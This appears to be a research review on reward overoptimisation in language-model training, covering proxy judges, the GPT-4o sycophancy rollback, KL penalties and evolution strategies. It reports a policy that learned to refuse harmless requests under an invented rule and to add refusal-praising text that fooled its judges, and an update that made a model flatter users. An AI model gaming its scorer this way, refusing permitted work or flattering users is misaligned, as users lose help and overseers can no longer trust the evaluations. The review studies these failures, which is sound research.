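Larger proxies and more labels both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped, but training on the same labels four times didn't. A larger policy gained less than a smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

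Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar gain. A KL limit that works for one method may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another, including evolution strategies, which the experiment did not cover.

### What later work changed

The 2024 work on direct alignment found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of gold scores, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

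Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

The limit on KL divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Ten times as many labels add only 2.3 to $\log M$. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper limit on the gain by about a quarter.

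To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain. A curve in $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, so the test barely distinguishes them. The predicted curve still explained about 95% of the variation when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The researchers did not use human preferences or train a policy.

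Their theory also helps explain why quality falls instead of levelling off. The proof that the gain is achievable uses a reward model that makes the best possible estimate from its labels. With such a model, further optimisation eventually stops helping but does no harm. The falling curves from 2022 suggest that real reward models give unfamiliar answers higher scores than their data justify.

### Judges that reason before scoring

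A more capable scorer might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), using a design modelled on the gold-standard experiment. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 scored examples to train smaller Qwen3 models as judges.

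Some of these judges output a score directly, as most earlier judges did. Others wrote out their reasoning first, having learned to do so by imitating the gold judge's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. The researchers used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, running GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

Most policies trained with the direct judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell sharply. Larger direct judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but even the one with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent it.

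Both scores rose with judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning. Greater accuracy alone does not explain the difference. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Never reached a high level |
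| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 0.859 | Reached a high level |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 0.893 | Reached a high level |

The 4B judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14B judge did, yet policies trained with it got much higher gold scores. Measuring agreement on existing answers can't show how a judge will score the answers a policy learns to write for it.

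The high gold scores were misleading. They rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed quickly, so Liu and colleagues read the answers. The Llama-3.1-8B policy was now refusing harmless requests, inventing a rule that prohibited them, and adding text that praised the refusal and was made to look separate from the answer. All 100 examples the researchers inspected followed this pattern. The gold judge's instructions already required very low scores for answers designed to manipulate it. The researchers rewrote those instructions to target the pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

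The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. GPT-4.1 gave the policy 89.6% on the creative writing portion of Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The benchmark used different prompts and compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. The policies trained from the other two base models did less well there.

Gao and colleagues had warned about both parts of this failure. They noted that their 2022 experiment measured only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the gold model's labels and what people want. In the 2026 study, the reasoning judges seem to have narrowed the first gap by reproducing the gold judge's blind spots, which left the policy free to exploit the second. Gao and colleagues also described adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy manipulates its scorer, but they thought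 their models were too weak for it. The newer policy needn't have planned to manipulate its judge, because GRPO makes high-scoring answers more probable. An accidental success with a manipulative phrase is enough to start the process.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case in deployed assistants involves approval from real users. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

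The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways to use memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's existing rewards. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

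By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numerical results look good.

These events are well documented, but OpenAI's explanation of their cause is tentative. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to cause the problem. It believed they had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings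 contributed. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The explanation is plausible because a small change in weighting can reverse the direction of training. OpenAI did not publish its weights, but suppose the main reward for a flattering reply is 0.30 lower than for a plain one, and the user-rating score is 0.50 higher before weighting. If the ratings have a weight of 0.5, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.05. If they have a weight of 0.7, flattery raises the total by 0.05, and GRPO will make it more probable.

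The user trial was also a poor check on this kind of error. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and usage. If users' immediate approval favours flattery, a trial based on their approval will favour it too. The judge study had the same weakness, because its evaluator could be fooled in the same way as the training judge.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty works best if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the reference model. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

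$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability for the answer and $r(y)$ is its score. Suppose the reference model writes an ordinary answer 90% of the time and a better one almost 10% of the time, with scores of 0 and 1. Once in a million attempts it writes nonsense that wrongly scores 10. With $\lambda = 1$, the better answer's share rises to 23% and the nonsense stays below 2%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the nonsense takes over 99.7% of the time. The penalty therefore protects the policy only if it is strong enough for the largest error within reach, and a penalty that strong also holds back real improvement.

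This may help explain why experiments with the penalty have had different results. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though they warned that the result could depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14B direct judge, and the gold score collapsed every time.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) had better results with the penalty when the reward came from a model. They trained Qwen2.5 policies on general instructions and GSM8K maths problems. For the instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preference labels and judged the final answers.

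| Method | Instructions, 3B policy: win rate | GSM8K with a judge, 1.5B policy: accuracy | GSM8K with a rule-based check, 0.5B policy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% | 52.1% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 44.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 67.8% | 56.2% |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained with a judge became almost unable to solve the problems, even though the judge could see the correct answers. The penalty prevented this collapse. It also raised the win rate on instructions, and because all of those runs already used early stopping, the gain did not come only from ending training sooner. With the rule-based check, which was much harder to exploit, the penalty only reduced what the policy learned. Only the last column averages several runs.

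The penalty also leaves the faulty score unchanged. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a KL limit narrows the choice of policies, but training still selects among them by the same faulty score. If the reference model already flatters users, staying close to it preserves the flattery. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a related problem that arises when a checker accepts some wrong answers. The penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model's mixture of right and wrong answers among those accepted. In one setting, where training would otherwise have improved on that mixture, a stronger penalty reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

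Early stopping works only if a developer can tell when quality has peaked, which requires a measure that doesn't share the reward's errors. With human raters, each check can take thousands of comparisons, as calculated earlier. In the 2026 study, the gold judge's scores would have encouraged the researchers to continue training, because they rose fastest after the policy had learned to deceive the judge.

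### Several reward models

Combining several reward models works best if they make different mistakes. If five models have independent errors of equal size, averaging their scores reduces the typical error to 45% of its original size. If half of the error variance comes from errors that all five share, the typical error falls only to 77%. An optimiser can then raise the average score by exploiting the shared errors.

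Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same human preferences or factuality labels. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. The disagreements grew as a policy was trained to maximise the score from one of the models.

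The researchers then combined five models at a time, using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. The last method lowers an answer's score more when the models' scores for it vary more. They first had to limit the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in each model's scores for a prompt, because otherwise the median would compare numbers on different scales. Groups of models that differed in pretraining did better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single model. But all the models gave high scores to some of the same features, so policies still produced summaries of the wrong length and overused formulaic layouts.

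Language models used as judges can share weaknesses too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward on GSM8K than a single evaluator did. But late in training, the group's reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell, as had also happened with a single evaluator.

### Smoother rewards and fresh labels

Gradient regularisation (the last row of the table above) penalises the size of the reward's gradient during training. This favours parameters where small changes barely affect the reward. Ackermann and colleagues assume that falsely high scores tend to form narrow peaks. For example, a wrong answer might fool a judge only with a particular arrangement of brackets, while a good answer would remain good after a slight rewording. They warn that the method could make matters worse if many similar answers all score too highly. Flattery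 may be such an error, since there are many ways to flatter someone and most could earn a thumbs-up.

Collecting fresh labels deals more directly with answers the reward model has never seen. The developer trains for a while, asks raters to compare the policy's new answers, updates the reward model and continues. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If the developer divides the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, the final gold score rises by

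$$\beta d \log k$$

Four rounds would add about $1.4\beta d$, and sixteen would add twice as much. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which the researchers did not test. Because $\alpha$ is unchanged, the loss from ordinary random error remains.

Fresh labels help only if raters recognise what is wrong with the new answers. A person who reads a thousand-word reply to a simple question can easily give it a low rating, and the next reward model can learn from that. But the gold judge in the 2026 study would have approved the invented rules again, and users who enjoy flattery would have given the sycophantic GPT-4o more thumbs-up ratings.

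## Tests of evolution strategies on preference scores

In July 2025, Korotyshova and colleagues warned that ESSA might not suit subjective feedback. They had tested it only on mathematics, which let them avoid the complications of a learned reward. They have since tested it on two collections of conversations, with a reward model scoring the answers, and by September 2026 they no longer listed subjective feedback as a limitation. The new experiments show that an evolution strategy (ES) can raise a reward model's score. But no person judged the answers, so we still don't know whether people would prefer them.

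### HelpSteer2

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 19,000 examples from HelpSteer2, then trained it on 1,300 further prompts with either ESSA or GRPO. A public reward model called ArmoRM scored every answer. ESSA adjusted only the singular values of the low-rank adapters, while GRPO trained all the adapters' weights. Each run lasted four hours on eight processors. The table gives the average reward on prompts held back from training.

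| Adapter rank | Before | ESSA | GRPO on adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.815 | 2.909 | 3.130 |
| 16 | 1.815 | 2.913 | 3.220 |
| 32 | 1.815 | 2.874 | 3.089 |

Both methods clearly raised the reward, but ESSA's gain was only 78% to 83% of GRPO's. On GSM8K and IFEval, by contrast, ESSA finished ahead of GRPO on adapters. The figures don't include a measure of variation between runs, but GRPO led at all three ranks, so its lead is unlikely to be due to luck.

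Noise in ESSA's scores could account for part of the gap. The rank-8 run had 40 generations, each with 36 candidates and 100 answers per candidate, and the reward rose by about 0.027 per generation. The published pseudocode draws a separate batch of prompts for each candidate. If the real runs did the same, a candidate could rank highly because it happened to get prompts on which the reward model gives every answer a high score. If the average scores for different prompts have a standard deviation of 1, a batch of 100 adds a random error of about 0.1 to each candidate's fitness, nearly four times the average progress per generation. Giving all candidates the same prompts would remove this error without any extra scoring.

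Korotyshova and colleagues also measured how the rank-16 models had changed.

| Model | Mean answer length | Distinct-2 | Generation entropy | Change in adapters, relative to their original size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 626 | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0 |
| ESSA | 745 | 0.613 | 0.735 | 2.403 |
| GRPO on adapters | 722 | 0.733 | 1.973 | 4.233 |

Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number, so a low value means a lot of repetition. Distinct-2 tripled with ESSA, and some of the gain in reward may reflect less repetitive answers. Almost any reader would welcome less repetition, so that part of the gain doesn't show whether ESSA can handle differences in taste.

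Generation entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If these values are in natural units, the model started with the equivalent of about 1.9 equally likely choices for each token. ESSA raised this to 2.1 and GRPO to 7.2. The jump with GRPO could mean that the phrasing became more varied or more careless, and the average doesn't show which.

ESSA stayed closer to the starting model than GRPO did, as measured by both entropy and the change in its adapters. That would be an advantage if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the starting model. But ESSA also gained less reward. A GRPO run stopped at a reward of 2.9 might have moved no further than ESSA did, so a fairer comparison would measure both models at the same reward.

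Answers became 19% longer with ESSA and 15% longer with GRPO. The researchers see no sign of disproportionate growth with either method. Per point of reward gained, though, ESSA lengthened answers more, by about 17% compared with 11% for GRPO. The extra length may have been useful, but these results don't suggest that ES leads to less padding than GRPO.

ArmoRM supplied both the training scores and the final scores. As in the judge experiments described earlier, a policy can get very high scores from the scorer used to train it without giving better answers, so a higher ArmoRM score is weak evidence of improvement.

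The initial fine-tuning also affected ESSA's results. When it used IFEval-style instructions instead of HelpSteer2 examples, ESSA finished only modestly behind on the HelpSteer2 reward. ESSA did worse when it started from the base model with untrained adapters. Training on other data can evidently provide directions that are useful for raising a preference score, but ESSA needs some to start with.

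### HH-RLHF and a second judge

In the second test, Korotyshova and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with ESSA and with GRPO on prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, using a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. ESSA's reward overtook GRPO's within the first hour and was still higher at the end. GPT-4o, acting as a separate judge, then compared answers from the two trained models. It preferred each model's answer 12% of the time and called the other 76% ties.

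ESSA's higher reward therefore brought no clear advantage when GPT-4o compared the answers. The reward model may have given higher scores for some feature of ESSA's answers that did not affect GPT-4o's judgements, or the GPT-4o comparison may have missed a small but real difference. If there were 500 comparisons with this many ties, the gap between wins and losses would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a true lead of 4 points could easily go undetected.

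An even result can also come from differences that cancel out. HH-RLHF mixes ordinary requests with attempts to provoke harmful replies. ESSA could have won on one kind of prompt and lost equally often on the other, and the totals would still be even.

GPT-4o compared ESSA's answers with GRPO's, not with those of the model both started from, so the tie doesn't show whether either method improved the answers. A small trial could test this for ESSA by having people compare its answers with the starting model's. With 400 pairs, a 55% win rate for ESSA would be two standard errors above an even split.

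The comparison may also overstate ESSA's advantage. For GSM8K and IFEval, the researchers published GRPO results at nine learning rates, which set the size of each update. The best rates were 0.0001 and 0.00005. For both preference tasks, they published GRPO results only at 0.00001. On GSM8K with rank-16 adapters, that rate gave an accuracy of 0.789, compared with 0.823 at the best rate. If a higher rate also improves GRPO on HH-RLHF, ESSA's lead in reward could shrink or disappear.

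Most of the July 2025 caution therefore still applies after the new tests. The reward models scored every answer immediately, so the feedback wasn't sparse. They also gave ESSA one score per answer, so the tests didn't cover disagreement among raters. Only the suggestion that ESSA might need a clear, accuracy-based reward to learn at all now looks too pessimistic.

### Whether ES exploits a faulty score less

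ES could still be the better choice for preferences if it exploited errors in the reward less than GRPO does. *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, a 2026 poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, claims that it does, based on the experiment with short answers described earlier.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B Instruct on only two prompts. One asked for the sum of 3 and 5, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. If $y$ is the model's answer and $s$ is the shortest correct answer, the reward was

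$$R = -\,|\text{length}(y) - \text{length}(s)|$$

where length is the number of characters. They tested the trained models on eight other short questions, such as the capital of France, and sampled 20 answers to each. ES used 30 variants and GRPO used groups of 30 answers, so both methods produced the same number of answers per prompt. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 steps. The table gives the main results, with the reward apparently rescaled so that the values are positive.

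| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO, penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| ES, perturbations of 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| ES, perturbations of 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

With the larger perturbations, ES achieved slightly higher reward than the best GRPO setting, with about half the KL divergence (0.813 compared with 1.591). Its reward also varied less across runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.008, compared with at least 0.038 for GRPO. However, GRPO's KL divergence varied so much between runs that the difference in KL divergence is only about 1.9 standard errors.

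GRPO moved less without a penalty than with one, which looks odd. This may be because the researchers left runs with nonsense answers out of the averages, so the first two rows describe only the runs without such answers.

ES produced no nonsense, but the two ES settings in the table had only eight runs between them. If ES produced nonsense in 31% of runs, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in eight.

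*Evolution Strategies at Scale* offers two explanations for the difference. The first is that GRPO adds randomness at every token, which gives it many chances to produce a symbol that earns a high reward. ES adds randomness only to the parameters. Each ES variant always chooses the most probable next token, so a rare string of symbols can't earn a reward unless a perturbation makes those symbols the most probable choices.

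The second explanation is that ES improves the average score of many slightly different models. If a trick works only with very precise parameter values, most of the neighbouring models won't perform it and the average stays low. Like the argument for gradient regularisation, this explanation is weaker for errors that survive small parameter changes. Slightly altered versions of a flattering model will mostly flatter too, so ES can still raise the average through flattery.

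The researchers say their explanation for why the methods behave differently is a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. The experiment used no preference data, and its eight test questions all had one-word or one-number answers. Dailey and colleagues estimated that ES moves a model a long way in directions that barely affect the task it is trained on. Eight short questions can't show whether this movement changes how the model handles a long conversation about a bereavement.

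The HelpSteer2 results are a closer test because a reward model supplied the score. They support the claim that ES changes the model less, but length grew more per point of reward with ES, which counts against the claim that it exploits a score less. ESSA also differs from the method in the conciseness experiment because it searches only the adapters' singular values.

### Perturbations that come from answers

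In *When Evolution Strategy Meets Language Models Tuning*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested another evolutionary method, Evolution Strategy Optimization (ESO), on human preferences. Despite its name, ESO works quite differently from ordinary ES.

Ordinary ES draws a random perturbation first and then scores the answers of the perturbed model. In ESO, the current model writes the answers first, and each answer supplies a perturbation. This perturbation appears to be a gradient, the direction in parameter space that most quickly makes the answer more probable. The fitness of the perturbation is the answer's score minus the average score. If $g_i$ is the gradient for answer $i$, $r_i$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the average over $n$ answers, the basic update would be

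$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)\,g_i$$

For example, if three answers score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, their weights are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The update makes the first answer more probable and the third less probable, and the second has no effect.

This is the formula for a basic policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO. It resembles the ES formula, with $g_i$ in place of the random numbers $\varepsilon_i$. The difference matters because a random perturbation of a model with billions of parameters points almost entirely in useless directions, whereas a gradient already points towards a particular answer. Calculating a gradient also requires backpropagation, which ordinary ES avoids.

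*Evolution Strategies at Scale* likewise describes ESO as a hybrid that explores by varying answers instead of parameters, and notes that it was used only in the last pass of supervised fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues report better results on various tasks but only "comparable" ones on human alignment. Even a better alignment result would be weak evidence of whether ES can learn preferences from random perturbations.

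### How many answers someone has to score

The four-hour rank-8 run on HelpSteer2 used 144,000 scored answers, an average of ten per second. A reward model can score answers at that rate. A person who took one minute per answer would need 2,400 hours, or 60 working weeks of 40 hours. Matching the reward model's pace would take 600 people working at once.

Three to five people rated each of the roughly 21,000 answers in HelpSteer2, giving about 63,000 to 105,000 individual scores. A single ESSA run used more scores than these raters supplied for the whole dataset. A developer can train a reward model on the human scores once and reuse it for many runs, but each run then also optimises for the reward model's errors.

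GRPO would be just as impractical with human raters, since it used 163,840 scored answers in the same test. On other tasks, the number of scored answers depends heavily on the method. With a 32-billion-parameter model and 16 processors, ESSA reached 83.5% on MATH-500 in 206 minutes, while GRPO took 394 minutes. But ESSA used about 623,000 scored answers and GRPO about 205,000. On IFEval, PPO scored 0.559 with 51,200 scored answers, while ESSA scored 0.555 with 34 times as many. ESSA saves time by using more scores, so it suits tasks scored by a program much better than tasks scored by people.

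Some versions of ES need less scoring. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, ES usually needed less than 20% as many scored answers as PPO or GRPO to reach the same accuracy on the Countdown puzzle. But those answers were checked exactly, and noisy preference labels greatly increase the number of scores needed to tell variants apart, as calculated earlier.

In the first version of their paper, Korotyshova and colleagues suggested that ES could train a deployed chatbot continuously on measures of user satisfaction. If users rate 2% of conversations, collecting 144,000 ratings would take 7.2 million conversations. Many users would also have to talk to experimental variants of the chatbot, some worse than the current model.

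People can supply the fitness directly when a search is small enough. In interactive evolutionary computation, a program shows a person several candidates, such as pictures or melodies, and uses the person's ratings to produce the next generation. The rater's patience limits the search. For example, 12 candidates in each of 15 generations would require 180 ratings, which is tedious but possible, while the ESSA run used 800 times as many.

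A person can also judge a picture at a glance, but each candidate in ESSA is a complete language model, and rating one as ESSA does would mean reading 100 answers. For a generation of 36 candidates, someone would have to read 3,600 answers before the first update, which would take 60 hours at a minute each.

Fatigue would also make those ratings less informative. If a tired rater's error rate in comparing answers rises from 10% to 25%, then by the earlier formula, a developer needs about 2.6 times as many comparisons to detect the same difference. A rater might also become harsher as the day goes on. If the developer showed all the answers from one candidate before moving to the next, later candidates would get lower scores even if their answers were no worse. Mixing the answers from all candidates in random order would turn that bias into noise, but reducing the noise would require more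 ratings from the same rater.

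## Using several scores and a population of models

In the conversation tests, ESSA and GRPO both received one score per answer. A developer could instead keep separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and search for several models that balance them differently. This takes more work, which may be unnecessary if a single score could express the same goals.

### Is one reward enough?

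In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed what researchers call the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the bolder claim that maximising reward could account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They imagined an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, how to use tools and how to persuade people to help. They acknowledged that many tasks have several objectives, but argued that one reward can represent a weighted combination of them.

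In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) objected that a weighted sum makes some reasonable trade-offs impossible. They added that an agent trained only on the total has to learn again when priorities change, while an agent that keeps the scores separate can adapt almost immediately. Silver and colleagues had treated methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues argued that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry, and that a method that handles lists is therefore more general.

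Both sides appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success alone, but it has produced animals with many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain. An animal needs to respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a system trained on one score might develop several internal goals in the same way, but they think it is more practical to design those goals into the system.

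For a developer, whether a suitable reward exists matters less than whether they can find it. Vamplew and colleagues point out that we can describe a squirrel as maximising "survival" without knowing how to build a reward that would make a robot behave like a squirrel.

### What a single reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) addressed part of the dispute mathematically. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. For each kind, they proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends on the current situation and action but not on earlier events. They assumed a finite environment and policies that always take the same action in the same situation.

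Suppose a robot keeps passing through two junctions and must turn left at one and right at the other, but it doesn't matter which junction gets which turn. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal has to make left and right equally good at each junction. Turning left at both is then optimal too, although it fails the task.

Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on batches of 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every batch, some sets had no suitable reward, so these failures also occur outside specially constructed examples.

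Several scores can express the junction task. One score could count left turns and another right turns, with at least one of each required. More generally, *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some set of Markov rewards.

The Markov restriction matters less for language models, because a reward model can score a whole answer at once. It can detect a switch between British and American spelling within an answer, but one answer doesn't show whether the language model uses the same spelling with every user. ES could reward consistency across users, because each variant's fitness covers a whole batch of prompts.

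In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) started from preferences instead of policies. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between gambles over which history occurs. They proved that a single Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if five conditions hold.

| Condition | What it requires | A preference that violates it |
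|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects are comparable, even if equally good | A rater can't rank an honest reply against a merciful one and doesn't think them equal |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Majorities prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, a detailed one to a question, and a question to a brief one |
| Independence | Mixing the same third prospect into A and B doesn't change their order | A developer accepts any model whose average harm stays below a limit |
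| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B | A rater refuses even the smallest risk of a harmful reply in return for a more helpful one |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier step can scale a preference between two futures by a fixed factor but can't reverse it | The robot should turn right only if it has just turned left |

The first four conditions come from the utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They are enough for one score to represent a single person's preferences if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, as it can when a reward model takes the whole conversation as input. Majority preferences can violate transitivity even when every individual's preferences meet all four conditions, as the cycle among three answers showed.

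Some people would also reject completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being unable to compare two options from being indifferent between them. A preference label that allows only "first", "second" and "tie" can't record this difference.

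Independence conflicts with a common kind of safety rule. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model whose average harmlessness is at least 0.5. Model A averages 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for harmlessness, while model B averages 0.9 and 0.4. The developer chooses A because B falls below the minimum. Now suppose half of all prompts go to a third model, with helpfulness of 0.5 and harmlessness of 1. The average scores become 0.45 and 0.8 with A, and 0.7 and 0.7 with B. Both options now meet the minimum, so the developer chooses B because it gives higher helpfulness. Adding the same model to both options has reversed the choice, which violates independence, but many people would still find the rule sensible.

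Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied rules that rank policies by their expected totals on several rewards. They proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of those totals. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot reproduce a rule that maximises the lowest score, maximises helpfulness subject to a minimum for harmlessness, or puts harmlessness first and uses helpfulness only to break ties.

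The proof requires the reward to rank every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate chose this strict standard because training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the other policies matters. If the reward only has to make one chosen deterministic policy optimal, a suitable reward always exists. But a developer would already need to know the right policy to construct that reward.

These results apply only to rewards for individual steps, and an optimiser can maximise other numbers. For example, ES can set each variant's fitness to the lower of its average helpfulness and average harmlessness, an objective that a Markov reward generally can't represent. For gradient methods, Skalse and Abate suggest following the gradient of a smooth function of the averages.

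### Where a weighted sum fails

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways. Answer A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.45 on both. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1-w$, the weighted sums are

$$A: w \qquad B: 1-w \qquad C: 0.45$$

Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so C never wins. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates C, though, so all three are on the Pareto front. If C had scored 0.55 on both, it would have won whenever $w$ was between 0.45 and 0.55.

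A language model can also choose between A and B at random, giving each half the time. It then averages 0.5 on both scores, which is better than C. A developer who cares only about averages can therefore ignore C. But half the answers would be harmful and the other half useless, so a developer who wants every answer to be acceptable would still choose C.

A single score can also represent that preference. The problem in this example comes from adding the two scores. If each answer's reward is instead the lower of the two, A and B get 0 and C gets 0.45, and GRPO can optimise this reward in the usual way.

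Weights can also misrepresent how much each quality influences training. Suppose three answers score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for harmlessness. With equal weights, their combined scores are 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45, so training favours the most helpful answer, which is also the least harmless. Harmlessness needs a weight above 0.8 to reverse the order, because its scores vary only a quarter as much. If both sets of scores were rescaled to have the same spread, they would cancel exactly with equal weights, and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

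*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) studies this type of conflict under several ways of combining scores and calls it a persistent failure. It proposes a controller based on covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise together. In the example, harmlessness and the combined score have negative covariance, so raising one lowers the other. When the objectives already improve together, the controller does about as well as an ordinary weighted sum.

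Another option is to change the weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports better trade-offs in fewer training steps than with fixed weights. However, no weights would make C the highest-scoring answer, so changing them could help the policy reach C only temporarily. The result would depend on when the weights changed and when training stopped.

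### How EvoPref selects models

A search can keep several models on the Pareto front instead of combining the scores. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) did this with a population of 32 low-rank adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct. A reward model scored helpfulness, the safety classifier Llama Guard scored harmlessness, and 100 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark measured honesty.

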